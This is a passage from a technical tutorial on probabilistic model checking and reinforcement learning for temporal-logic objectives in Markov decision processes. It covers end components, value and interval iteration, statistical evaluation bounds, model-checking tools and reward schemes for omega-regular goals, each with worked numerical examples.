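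- G a is the complement of F (not a).
- GF a requires that for every n, a holds at some step k ≥ n. This is a countable intersection of countable unions, and intersections come from unions and complements.

Other formulas work in the same way, because each temporal operator ranges only over time steps, of which there are countably many.

Automata give a second proof. The state of a deterministic automaton after k letters depends only on those letters, so "visits an accepting state infinitely often" has the same form as GF a. The argument is less direct for a nondeterministic automaton because one trace can have uncountably many runs, and a union over all of them might leave the permitted collection. McNaughton's conversion to a deterministic automaton removes the problem. Every property that a Büchi automaton recognises therefore has a well-defined probability, including those that LTL can't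 express. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Computing Conditional Probabilities in Markovian Models Efficiently*, credit this result to Vardi.

The satisfying share is the total probability of the paths that satisfy the formula. In the running example, two of the three paths satisfy FG a or FG b, but the share isn't 2/3 because the paths aren't equally likely.

### The induced Markov chain and its bottom components

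Now fix a memoryless policy π on the product. Averaging over its choice of action α, which may be an epsilon-action, gives a Markov chain on the pairs of environment and automaton states:

P_π(v,v') = sum over α of π(α | v) · P(v,α,v'),

where π(α | v) is the probability that the policy chooses α in v.

A policy with unlimited memory also induces a Markov chain, but in the construction Baier and colleagues use, each state is an entire finite path. These states form an infinite tree in which no state recurs. A memoryless policy on the product keeps the chain finite, which makes its long-run behaviour easy to describe.

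A bottom strongly connected component, or bottom component for short, is a set of states in which every state can reach every other and which no transition leaves. *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018) states the two facts that matter about finite Markov chains:

1. With probability 1, the path enters a bottom component.
2. With probability 1, it then visits every state of that component infinitely often.

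Both facts follow from one argument. In a chain with n states, every state has a route of at most n steps to some bottom component. Let c be the smallest probability of such a route. Since c is positive, the probability of still being outside all bottom components after k · n steps is at most (1 − c)^k, which tends to 0 as k grows. Within a component, the chance of visiting any given state in the next n steps also has a fixed positive lower bound, wherever the path currently is, so the probability of never visiting that state again is 0. The argument fails for infinite chains, where a path can eventually leave each state and never return to it.

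A bottom component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. A path that enters an accepting component visits that state infinitely often with probability 1, while a path that enters any other bottom component never visits an accepting state again. The acceptance probability is therefore the probability of reaching an accepting component, as Shao and Kwiatkowska prove for their product with a counter.

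Other acceptance conditions change only the test for whether a component is accepting. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) uses Rabin automata, for which a component is accepting if, for at least one pair (C,D), it contains a state from D and none from C. For parity automata, the smallest number in the component must be even.

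The bottom components depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so a very small change in a policy can greatly change the satisfaction probability. In the corridor example from the first section, the left room has label a and leads back to the corridor, while the right room has no exit. A policy that always turns left satisfies GF a with probability 1, because it stays in a component made up of the corridor and the left room. A policy that turns left with probability 0.999 eventually turns right, so the only bottom component is the right room and the satisfaction probability is 0.

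### The equations for a fixed policy

Let x(v) be the acceptance probability from the pair v. These numbers solve a system of linear equations:

- x(v) = 1 if v belongs to an accepting component;
- x(v) = 0 if no accepting component is reachable from v;
- x(v) = sum over v' of P_π(v,v') · x(v') for every other pair.

The system has exactly one solution, which standard methods find in polynomial time. The second line is necessary because, without it, the equation for a dead end that only leads back to itself would be x(v) = x(v), which is true for any number.

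For FG a or FG b, take the four-state LDBA from before and let the automaton read L(s). The policy picks "go" in s0, ε1 in s1 and ε2 in s2, and stays in q0 if it lands in s3. Its chain has three bottom components with one pair each: (s1,q1) and (s2,q2), which are accepting, and (s3,q0), which isn't. The equations are

- x(s1,q1) = x(s2,q2) = 1;
- x(s3,q0) = 0;
- x(s1,q0) = x(s1,q1) = 1;
- x(s2,q0) = x(s2,q2) = 1;
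- x(s0,q0) = 0.6 · x(s1,q0) + 0.3 · x(s2,q0) + 0.1 · x(s3,q0) = 0.9.

If the policy chooses "try" in s0, the last line becomes 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8. Choosing each of the two actions with probability 0.5 leads to s1, s2 and s3 with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, so x(s0,q0) = 0.85.

Here we can substitute the values in turn because the chain has no loops outside its bottom components. Suppose s3 instead had an action "return" that leads back to s0, and the policy used it. The equation for the initial pair would then be x = 0.9 + 0.1 · x, which gives x = 1. Adding the probabilities of succeeding at the first attempt, the second, the third and so on gives the same value: 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + ... = 1.

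The solution is the acceptance probability, which equals the satisfaction probability only if the policy doesn't cause satisfying paths to be rejected by jumping too early or making the wrong jump. Jackermeier and Abate overlook this condition when they equate the two probabilities for every policy.

### The distribution over satisfying paths

The distribution over all paths is easy to confuse with the distribution over satisfying paths only. Under "go", 60% of all paths end in s1, but two thirds of the paths that satisfy FG a or FG b end there.

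The second distribution is conditional on the formula holding. It assigns each set of paths the probability that a path lies in the set and satisfies the formula, divided by the satisfaction probability. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* that a conditional probability is undefined if the condition has probability 0. A policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0 therefore has no distribution over satisfying paths.

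There is also a formula for single steps. Let h(v) be the satisfaction probability from the pair v, and assume that the policy makes the right jumps, so that h solves the equations above. Starting from v, the probability that the next pair is v' and the path goes on to satisfy the formula is P_π(v,v') · h(v'). Dividing by h(v) gives the transition probability among satisfying paths:

P_π(v,v') · h(v') / h(v).

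For a fixed v, these values add up to 1, because h(v) is the sum of P_π(v,v') · h(v') over all v'. The satisfying paths therefore follow their own Markov chain, which puts more weight on transitions that improve the chance of success and none on transitions that rule it out. This reweighting is the Doob h-transform, which *Strong transience for one-dimensional Markov chains with asymptotically zero drifts* (2022) uses to condition a chain on reaching a particular state.

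Applied to the initial pair, the formula gives:

| Policy in s0 | Share that satisfies the formula | s1 among satisfying paths | s2 among satisfying paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | 0.9 | 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 | 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 |
| try | 0.8 | 0.8/0.8 = 1 | 0 |
| even mix | 0.85 | 0.7/0.85 ≈ 0.82 | 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.18 |

Conditioning multiplies the probability of a longer history from v to w by h(w)/h(v), the ratio of the chance of success at w to that at v, because the intermediate values of h cancel.

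The calculation has to use pairs of environment and automaton states, because an environment state alone may not determine h. In the variant of the running example where s2 has an action "leave" that leads to s1, a path can be in s1 after satisfying (not b) U a or after violating it. The chance of success is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

In general, no policy produces the conditional distribution, because conditioning on satisfaction changes the environment's own probabilities, as if "go" could never lead to s3. Conditioning also changes how often the actions appear. Under the even mix, "go" is taken in half of all paths but in 0.45/0.85, or about 53%, of the satisfying ones. Someone who estimates the policy by counting actions in successful runs alone would therefore misjudge it and underestimate the risk of its actions.

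Baier and colleagues turn the step formula into a general construction for Markov chains. To condition on reaching a set of goal states, they make two copies of the chain. The first copy uses the reweighted probabilities until the path reaches a goal state, and the second continues with the original ones because the condition has been met. For a temporal formula, they first build the product and take the accepting components as the goal. They can then use ordinary computations on the new chain to find any quantity for the satisfying paths, such as the average number of steps to reach a. In an accepting component, h is 1 everywhere, so the step formula leaves the probabilities there unchanged.

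A simpler way to obtain satisfying paths is rejection sampling, which runs the policy, discards the runs that fail and starts again. Češka and colleagues compare this to a method that redirects every transition into a state from which the formula can no longer be satisfied back to the initial state. In the running example, "go" then leads back to s0 instead of to s3. The probability y of ending in s1 solves y = 0.6 + 0.1 · y, which gives 2/3 again. On larger models, the many loops back to the start can make the equations slow to solve by repeated approximation.

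The policy that maximises a conditional probability may not maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. If the aim is for satisfying paths to end in s1, "try" is best, with a conditional probability of 1, although it satisfies the formula less often than "go". Maximising the numerator and denominator separately does not work either. The highest probability of ending in s1 is 0.8, from "try", and the highest satisfaction probability is 0.9, from "go", but neither policy has a conditional probability equal to their quotient, about 0.89. Češka and colleagues instead fix a threshold λ and find a policy that maximises the numerator minus λ times the denominator. For λ = 0.9, "go" gives 0.6 − 0.81 = −0.21 and "try" gives 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.08. Since the second value is positive, a conditional probability of at least 0.9 is achievable. Repeating this with different thresholds gives increasingly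 close estimates of the maximum, and in some of their experiments it was orders of magnitude faster than redirecting the failures.

### What the satisfying share leaves out

Two policies can have the same satisfaction probability but distribute it differently over the satisfying paths. Suppose s0 had a third action, "split", that led to s1 and s2 with probability 0.45 each and to s3 with probability 0.1. Both "split" and "go" would satisfy FG a or FG b with probability 0.9, but "split" would divide that probability equally between the two zones instead of two to one. Someone who cares about this balance has to state it as a separate objective.

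Finite delay also does not affect the satisfaction probability. If s0 had an action "wait" that changed nothing, a policy could wait a million steps, then take "go", and still achieve 0.9. Only waiting forever would reduce the probability, to 0. For recurring tasks such as GF a, a policy that reaches a state labelled a every second step has the same satisfaction probability as one that does so every thousandth step.

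Jackermeier and Abate therefore train their policies on an objective that discounts every time step, and accept that the resulting policies may satisfy the formula slightly less often. They report the average number of steps alongside the success rate. In a 7 × 7 grid world with randomly placed letters, their method and an earlier one, GCRL-LTL, both achieved a success rate of 1.00 on one task, but GCRL-LTL needed 25.6 steps on average and theirs needed 9.5. The satisfaction probability doesn't measure this difference.

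### Exact evaluation of a policy

We cannot test a policy against GF a by running it many times and counting successes, because no finite run counts as a success or a failure. Whatever has happened so far, a may still recur forever or never hold again.

Counting visits to accepting states is a common substitute. For recurring tasks, Jackermeier and Abate report the average number of visits per episode, for example 17.8 for their method and 6.7 for GCRL-LTL on one task in the grid world. This average is useful for measuring speed, but it can rank policies in the wrong order. In the corridor, a 100-step episode allows up to 50 turns. A policy that turns left with probability 0.99 gets through an entire episode without turning right about 60% of the time and averages about 39 visits to a, but its probability of satisfying GF a is 0. A slower policy that never turns right and visits a ten times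 per episode scores far lower, although it satisfies the formula with probability 1.

If the transition probabilities are known, a model checker can compute the satisfaction probability from the induced chain, with no sampling error. Shao and Kwiatkowska evaluate learned policies this way. Their learner doesn't use the transition probabilities, but the experimenters know them because they built the test environments. They combine the environment and the learned policy into a Markov chain and use the model checker PRISM to compute the probability that the formula is satisfied. They point out that earlier papers judged policies indirectly, by inspecting learned values or comparing rewards, which makes it hard to tune a method's parameters. Satisfaction probabilities can be compared between methods even if the methods use different rewards.

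A model checker given the formula computes the probability that the policy's path satisfies it. If the checker is given the product's accepting pairs instead, it computes the probability of acceptance, which the policy's bad jumps can also reduce.

Exact evaluation needs a finite chain of manageable size. Matsumoto and colleagues shrink the chain before building the product by replacing a sequence of transitions with a single transition that has the same effect on the automaton. For G(a implies F b), one transition can replace reading {a} and then {b}, because the two steps leave the automaton in the same state as reading {b} alone and pass through no state that could change whether the formula is satisfied. In their introductory example, this reduces a chain from six states to four. The usual method of merging equivalent states would not shrink that chain, because no two of its states behave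 alike. On benchmark models, their tool was up to 18 times as fast as the model checker Storm without the reduction, with the clearest gains on complex formulas.

### Evaluation by sampling

If the chain is too large or its probabilities are unknown, sampling remains possible for formulas that a finite run can decide. Each run then counts as 1 or 0, and the average estimates the satisfaction probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, which *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) traces back to Okamoto's work of 1959 for this case, the average of k independent runs is off by ε or more with probability at most

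2 · exp(−2kε²).

This stays below δ if k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so about 3.689/0.0002, or roughly 18,400, runs are enough. For an error below 0.1 with the same confidence, 185 are enough. The number doesn't depend on the size of the environment or on the formula, but each extra decimal place of accuracy multiplies it by 100. PRISM offers a simulation method based on this bound for models that are too large to solve.

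The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes, needs fewer runs than Hoeffding's inequality. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. It is widest when half the runs succeed, and even then about 9,700 runs are enough for an error of 0.01. The two intervals differ most when the share of successful runs is near 0 or 1. If all of 500 runs succeed, the 95% interval for the satisfaction probability starts at 0.939 with Hoeffding's inequality and at 0.993 with Clopper–Pearson.

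Published success rates are often estimated from fewer runs. Jackermeier and Abate train each method five times with different random seeds and test each resulting policy in 500 episodes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the success rate of a single policy is accurate to about 0.061, and the average over the five policies to about 0.027. The spread they report between seeds shows how much training results vary, not how precisely the tests measured any one policy.

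Some runs remain undecided even for simple formulas. Under (not b) U a, a run that lands in s3 never reaches a or b, so its labels alone never settle the outcome. Evaluators usually stop after a time limit and count undecided runs as failures. That is correct for runs in s3, but if the policy is slow, some runs that would have succeeded later are also counted as failures, and the estimate is too low. Correcting this error takes a longer time limit rather than more runs.

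Knowing which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, solves this problem and extends sampling to formulas such as GF a. The evaluator continues each run in the product until it enters a bottom component, then checks whether that component is accepting. Almost every run enters one after finitely many steps, and the same sample sizes apply. If the possible transitions are unknown too, a run can seem to have entered a bottom component when it hasn't. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (2020) considers this case, where almost every run still ends in a good or a bad component but the observer doesn't know which states belong to it. For example, after a hundred left turns in the corridor, the observer can't tell a policy that always turns left from one that turns right once in a thousand times.

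## Computing the highest satisfaction probability when the transition probabilities are known

For a fixed policy, the acceptance probability is the probability of reaching an accepting bottom component of the induced chain. To find the best policy, a planner has to consider the bottom components that any policy could produce. These all come from end components of the product, so the planner doesn't have to try the policies one by one.

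### End components

An end component consists of a non-empty set R of states and, for each state in R, at least one available action, under two conditions:

- these actions never lead outside R, whatever their random outcome;
- using only these actions, a policy can get from every state in R to every other.

In the corridor example where the right room has no exit, the corridor and the left room form an end component with the actions "turn left" and "return". Adding "turn right" would violate the first condition. The right room forms another end component by itself. In the running example, s1, s2 and s3 each form an end component with the action "stay", and s0 belongs to none because no action leads back to it.

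An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. When two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, because a policy can cross from one to the other through the shared state. Maximal end components therefore never overlap, so there are at most as many of them as there are states. The total number of end components can be exponential in the number of states.

Two results that de Alfaro proved in 1997, and on which Weinhuber and colleagues also rely, connect end components to long-run behaviour:

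1. Once a path is in an end component, some policy keeps it there forever and takes every action of the component infinitely often with probability 1.
2. Under any policy, even one with unlimited memory, the states and actions that occur infinitely often form an end component with probability 1.

For the first result, the policy can pick uniformly among the component's actions. R is then a single bottom component of the induced chain. For the second, suppose a path takes action α in state v infinitely often, and α leads to v' with positive probability. The path has infinitely many chances to enter v', so with probability 1 it enters v' infinitely often. Recurring actions thus lead only to recurring states. From some step on, the path uses only these states and actions and keeps returning to each of them, so each state can reach all the others.

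### The algorithm

With a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs, the planner proceeds as follows:

1. Build the reachable part of the product.
2. Find its maximal end components.
3. Keep those that contain an accepting pair or transition, and let T be the set of all their pairs.
4. Find a policy that maximises the probability of reaching T.
5. Follow this policy outside T. Inside T, switch to a policy that stays in the current component and keeps returning to an accepting pair or transition.

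For the second step, the standard method computes the strongly connected components of the product's graph and deletes every action that might leave its component. It also deletes states that have no actions left, along with the actions that might lead to them, and repeats the procedure until nothing changes. This takes polynomial time. *INTERLEAVE* (2025) presents a faster algorithm for symbolic models, which represent sets of states compactly instead of listing them. The decomposition also extends to robust models, where the transition probabilities are known only to lie in given sets. Checking whether a state can stay inside a candidate set then requires solving a linear programme, and *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that a cubic number of these checks is enough.

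The algorithm is correct because the highest acceptance probability equals the highest probability of reaching T. Under any policy on the product, the pairs and actions that occur infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. If the run is accepting, this component contains an accepting element, so it lies inside one of the components that the third step keeps, and the path has reached T. A policy's acceptance probability therefore never exceeds its probability of reaching T. A policy that maximises the probability of reaching T and then switches to the staying policy achieves this maximum as its acceptance probability, because it accepts with probability 1 once it reaches T.

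In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a machine that can attempt a job in two ways. A safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise starts over, and a risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise requires a reset. The machine must finish the job, stay finished, and use the risky procedure at least once. In the product, the finished state appears in two end components, and only the one where the machine has used the risky procedure is accepting. A policy that always uses the risky procedure and resets after each failure reaches that component with probability 1.

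The third step takes more work with a Rabin automaton. Suppose a state labelled a has an action "stay" and an action "leave", which leads to an unlabelled state whose only action returns. The maximal end component contains both states, so a policy that keeps visiting both violates FG a. The first state with only the action "stay" is a smaller end component that satisfies the formula. For each Rabin pair (C,D), the planner therefore deletes the states in C and recomputes the maximal end components of what remains. An LDBA avoids this recomputation because, after the jump, "leave" leads to the rejecting sink, so the state with "stay" is already a maximal end component.

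### Why a deterministic memoryless policy suffices

Inside an accepting component, the policy can steer towards one accepting pair. From every other pair, it takes an action of the component that has a positive probability of moving a step closer to the accepting pair. From the accepting pair, it takes any action of the component. The induced chain then has a single bottom component, which contains the accepting pair, so the path returns there infinitely often with probability 1. This policy needs neither memory nor randomness. If acceptance is on transitions, the policy steers towards the pair where an accepting transition starts and takes that transition's action there.

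Let x(v) be the highest probability of reaching T from a pair v outside T. The policy should choose actions that preserve this value on average, and it must also make progress towards T. The construction starts with T and repeatedly adds any pair that has a value-preserving action with a positive probability of entering the current set, assigning that action to the pair. Every pair with a positive value is eventually added. Suppose some were left over, and consider those with the highest value. Their value-preserving actions would lead only to pairs in this group, never to T, and every other action would lower the probability of success, so their value couldn't be as high as assumed.

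Under the resulting policy, the path reaches T or pairs of value 0 with probability 1. The expected value stays constant along the path, so the probability of reaching T is x(v). When the policy runs in the environment, the automaton state serves as its memory.

The argument relies on having only one kind of accepting event. A generalised Büchi automaton has several accepting sets and requires each to recur. Suppose both rooms lead back to the corridor and the task is GF a and GF b. A generalised automaton with a single state can check this by marking the letters that contain a as one set and those that contain b as the other. The product is then no larger than the environment, so the automaton adds no memory and every deterministic memoryless policy fails, as in the original corridor. Turning left or right at random succeeds with probability 1. An ordinary Büchi automaton needs extra states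 to track which label comes next, and with these states a deterministic memoryless policy can succeed again.

### The equations for reaching T

The values x(v) satisfy the Bellman equations, which differ from those for a fixed policy only in the maximum over actions:

- x(v) = 1 if v belongs to T;
- x(v) = 0 if no policy can reach T from v;
- x(v) = max over α of (sum over v' of P(v,α,v') · x(v')) for every other pair.

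The equations can have several solutions, and the correct one is the smallest. A linear programme finds it by minimising the sum of all x(v) subject to the first two lines and, for every other pair v and every action α available there,

x(v) ≥ sum over v' of P(v,α,v') · x(v').

Any numbers that meet these constraints are at least as large as the probability of reaching T within n steps, for every n and every policy. The values are therefore the smallest numbers that meet the constraints.

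For FG a or FG b, the product of the running example with the four-state LDBA has fifteen reachable pairs when the automaton reads L(s). Eight of them are maximal end components, each with the single action "stay":

- (s1,q0), (s2,q0) and (s3,q0), where the policy never jumps;
- (s1,q1) and (s2,q2), where it has made the right jump;
- (s1,q3), (s2,q3) and (s3,q3), where the automaton is in the sink.

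Only (s1,q1) and (s2,q2) are accepting, so they make up T. The pair (s2,q1) also contains an accepting automaton state, but the next letter leads to the sink. T is unreachable from ten pairs, including (s3,q0) and both pairs that result from a jump in s0. Three equations remain, in which the values follow the order of the actions:

- x(s1,q0) = max(x(s1,q0), 1, 0) = 1, for "stay", ε1 and ε2;
- x(s2,q0) = max(x(s2,q0), 0, 1) = 1, for the same actions;
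- x(s0,q0) = max(0.6 + 0.3, 0.8, 0, 0) = 0.9, for "go", "try", ε1 and ε2.

The result matches the best policy found earlier, which takes "go" and jumps only after seeing where it led.

For FG a alone, the environment and the algorithm stay the same, but the automaton no longer has q2 or the jump to it, and T shrinks to (s1,q1). T can no longer be reached from (s2,q0), so x(s2,q0) is 0. "Go" now gives a satisfaction probability of 0.6 and "try" gives 0.8, so "try" is optimal.

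Verification often concerns the worst case instead, such as the lowest probability that a protocol works under any scheduling of its processes. As Forejt and colleagues show, this lowest probability equals 1 minus the highest probability of the negated formula. The planner has to build a separate automaton for the negation. Minimising the acceptance probability on the original LDBA product would give 0, because a policy can avoid jumping. In the running example, the lowest satisfaction probability for FG a or FG b is 0.8, which results from choosing "try".

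### Loops that keep the upper bound stuck

Value iteration solves the equations by repeated substitution. It starts with x(v) = 1 for v in T and 0 elsewhere, then in each round replaces each remaining x(v) with the right-hand side of its equation. After n rounds, x(v) is the highest probability of reaching T within n steps, so the values rise towards the correct ones.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop. A common rule is to stop when no estimate changes by more than some small ε in a round. In an example by Forejt and colleagues, this rule with ε = 0.001 stops after 23 rounds with an error of about 0.0015. The error can be much larger. Suppose a state returns to itself with probability 0.999 and otherwise succeeds or fails with equal probability. Its true probability of success is 0.5, but with the same ε the computation stops after the first round, which raises the estimate only from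 0 to 0.0005. Measuring the change relative to the current estimate helps, but the computation still stops at about 0.25.

A second iteration from above would show how large the error can still be. But if it starts from 1, it may never move. Add an unlabelled state h to the running example, with an action "step" from s0 to h and an action "back" from h to s0. For FG a or FG b, let x be the value of (s0,q0) and y the value of (h,q0). Leaving out the early jumps, which are worth 0, the equations are

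x = max(y, 0.9, 0.8) and y = x.

Any number from 0.9 to 1, assigned to both pairs, is a solution. Starting from 0, the iteration reaches the correct solution, 0.9. Starting from 1, it stays at 1, because each pair's value is computed from the other's, although no policy achieves a probability of 1. Searching for pairs with value 0 doesn't help, since both pairs can reach T. In a similar example by Palasamudram and colleagues, the bounds for the initial state settle at 0.5 and 1, however long the iteration runs.

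The repair works because all states in a maximal end component outside T have the same value, since a policy can move from any of them to the best exit with probability 1. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) describes how to collapse the component into one state, keeping only the actions that can leave the component. In the example, again leaving out the jumps, the new state has the actions "go" and "try", so its equation is x = max(0.9, 0.8). The iteration from above now also reaches 0.9. A component without exits gets the value 0.

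Interval iteration, also called bounded value iteration, runs both iterations on the collapsed product and stops when the bounds are close enough. By de Alfaro's second result, every policy now ends with probability 1 in T or in a component without exits. After n rounds, the gap between the bounds is at most the highest probability of having reached neither, which tends to 0 as n grows. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) gives an implementation with a machine-checked correctness proof.

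Loops can also produce a bad policy even when the values are correct. In s0, "step" and "go" both attain 0.9, but a policy that always takes "step" and "back" never reaches T. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by recording the policy during the iteration from below and changing an action only when the new one is strictly better. The policy then keeps "go" in s0, because "go" raises the value to 0.9 first and "step" never improves on it.

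### The cost of the whole procedure

Finding the end components and solving the linear programme both take time polynomial in the size of the product. The whole procedure is polynomial in the size of the environment but, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because the automaton can be that large. Forejt and colleagues point out that in practice the formula and its automaton are usually much smaller than the environment.

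Value iteration and policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and switches to better actions, can both take exponentially many rounds. The number of rounds depends more on a model's structure than on its size. In benchmarks by Forejt and colleagues, value iteration needed 825 rounds and 2.3 seconds for a wireless network protocol with 1.6 million states, but 70,681 rounds and 369 seconds for a consensus protocol with 166,000 states. The linear programmes for both models were too large to solve.

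### Model-checking tools

PRISM originally handled LTL with deterministic Rabin automata. In 2016, Sickert and Křetínský's *MoChiBA* replaced this part of the tool with one based on LDBAs. It computes the maximal end components once, without the repeated computations that Rabin pairs require. It also offers epsilon-actions only in end components of the product with the automaton's initial component. This restriction doesn't lower the maximum satisfaction probability, because their translation makes it safe to delay a jump and, by de Alfaro's second result, a run that waits reaches such a component with probability 1. In the running example, the restriction removes both jumps in s0.

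They tested 16 properties of a randomised mutual exclusion protocol, with a limit of one hour and 12 GB of memory for each. These are some of the times for the larger version of the protocol, in seconds:

| Property | MoChiBA | PRISM | PRISM with Rabinizer | IscasMC, breakpoint | IscasMC, Rabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four processes all return to state 10 infinitely often (lowest probability) | 11 | failed | 572 | 18 | 641 |
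| Three linked conditions of the form "GF ... or FG ..." (highest probability) | 10 | 1,293 | 137 | 29 | 143 |
| Process 1 stays in state 0 until process 2 is in state 10 (highest probability) | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Process 1 is in state 0 after six steps (highest probability) | 3 | under 1 | under 1 | 19 | 16 |

MoChiBA was the only one of the five to finish every property. On the larger version, it was the fastest on nine properties, tied on one and slower than at least one competitor on six. PRISM's built-in method failed on six. The comparison covers only one protocol, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the automata, because MoChiBA also stored states differently from the PRISM configurations and included several other optimisations.

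PRISM and Storm are now the two main tools for Markov chains and MDPs, according to *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025). *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 tool comparison whose LTL category included both, along with ePMC and MultiGain 2.0, an extension of PRISM. The category had no speed tests, and the paper describes tool support for advanced problems such as LTL as still in its infancy.

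Support for the reachability step is much more mature. For years, tools used stopping rules like the one above and could return arbitrarily wrong results. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compares the alternatives in the model checkers Storm and mcsta. It recommends optimistic value iteration as a sensible default, although other methods do better on some models. Optimistic value iteration iterates from below, guesses upper bounds slightly above the results, and checks that another round wouldn't raise any of them. If none would rise, the guesses satisfy the constraints of the linear programme, so they are valid upper bounds.

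Linear programming is exact in theory, but solvers that use floating-point arithmetic introduce rounding errors. Hartmanns and colleagues constructed a simple family of MDPs on which every floating-point solver they tested gave wrong results. They therefore also tested exact rational arithmetic, which avoids rounding errors.

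## Rewards that make reinforcement learning maximise satisfaction probability

A planner can find the best policy by computing end components and solving equations, but only if it knows the transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning works without them, but its algorithms maximise expected reward rather than the probability of satisfying a formula. To use one on the product, a designer has to choose rewards so that the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest acceptance probability.

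The return of a path is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount factors of all earlier steps. Most of the experiments below use Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q(v,α) of the expected return for each pair v of environment and automaton states and each action α. After a step from v to v' with reward r and discount factor g, the algorithm moves Q(v,α) a little towards

r + g · (max over α' of Q(v',α')).

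The learned policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each pair.

### Why a reward for every accepting visit fails

The obvious scheme pays 1 for every visit to an accepting pair and uses the same discount factor g at every step. But acceptance only requires infinitely many visits, however rare they are. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare two policies:

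- Policy A visits an accepting pair every ten steps, with probability 1.
- Policy B visits one at every step with probability 0.5, and otherwise never.

A is better, since its acceptance probability is 1 and B's is 0.5. If the visits start immediately, A's return is 1 + g^10 + g^20 + ... = 1/(1 − g^10), and B's expected return is 0.5/(1 − g). B earns more whenever 1 + g + ... + g^9 is greater than 2, which holds for every g above about 0.5. Raising g increases B's advantage. At g = 0.99, A earns 10.5 and B earns 50, and as g approaches 1 the ratio tends to 5, because A averages 0.1 per step and B averages 0.5.

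Lowering g doesn't always help either, because a low g favours early visits. If A's visits come at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on, and B's possible visits come at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, B earns at least five times as much reward as A for every g.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, use a similar example in which one action leads to a visit every second step and the other, with probability α, leads to a visit at every step. They state that the second, risky action has the higher return for every g if α is between 1/2 and 1. The returns are 1/(1 − g²) and α/(1 − g), so this is true only if g > 1/α − 1. For α = 0.6 this means g > 2/3, which still includes the discount factors people normally use.

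The problem does not appear in the running example because once a run reaches accepting pairs for good, it visits one at every step. If "go" led with probability 0.9 to a loop in which only one pair in ten was accepting, "try" would earn almost nine times as much reward as "go" for g close to 1, although it would still satisfy the formula with lower probability.

Rewards based on Rabin automata can also be negative. In 2014, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues proposed picking one Rabin pair (C,D) and giving a positive reward in D and a large penalty in C. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then so does the policy that maximises this reward for a suitable pair. Hahn and colleagues refute this with a 2 × 2 grid. The robot starts in one corner, the two neighbouring cells are the zones where it may settle, and the opposite corner is forbidden. "Go" leads to either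 neighbour of the current cell, and "rest" stays put. Going once and then resting always succeeds. But each Rabin pair rewards only one of the zones, so a robot that maximises the reward leaves the other zone and risks entering the forbidden corner. If "go" leads to each neighbour with probability 1/2, this robot has a 2/3 probability of reaching the rewarded zone from the start.

### Returns that depend on the number of visits

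If a run makes N accepting visits and z is slightly below 1, then 1 − z^N is 1 when the run is accepting, since N is then infinite, and close to 0 when N is small. Its value doesn't depend on when the visits happen. Three reward schemes use this quantity, though their inventors arrived at it in different ways.

Hahn and colleagues add a goal state to the product. At each accepting transition, the process moves to the goal with probability 1 − z and otherwise continues as usual. Only reaching the goal gives a reward. A path with N accepting transitions reaches the goal with probability 1 − z^N, so policy A reaches it with probability 1 and policy B with probability 0.5.

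For a fixed deterministic memoryless policy, let a be its acceptance probability, p(z) its probability of reaching the goal, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before the path enters a bottom component. Then

a ≤ p(z) ≤ a + (1 − z) · f.

The lower bound holds because every accepting run reaches the goal with probability 1. For the upper bound, a run that ends in a rejecting component can reach the goal only before entering that component, and 1 − z^N is at most N · (1 − z). There are finitely many such policies, so f has a largest value, and there is a gap d between the best acceptance probability and the next best. If (1 − z) times the largest f is less than d, the policy most likely to reach the goal also has the highest acceptance probability. If the best acceptance probability is 1, every z between 0 and 1 works, because a policy that is certain to reach the goal can't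 reach a rejecting component.

In the running example, let every environment action taken from an accepting pair count as an accepting transition, and let the automaton for FG a or FG b read L(s). With z = 0.99, "go" followed by the right jump has value 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.901. The extra 0.001 comes from s3, where the policy can jump to an accepting automaton state and has one chance to reach the goal before the next letter sends the automaton to the sink. "Try" has value 0.802 and a jump in s0 has value 0.01, so the ranking is correct.

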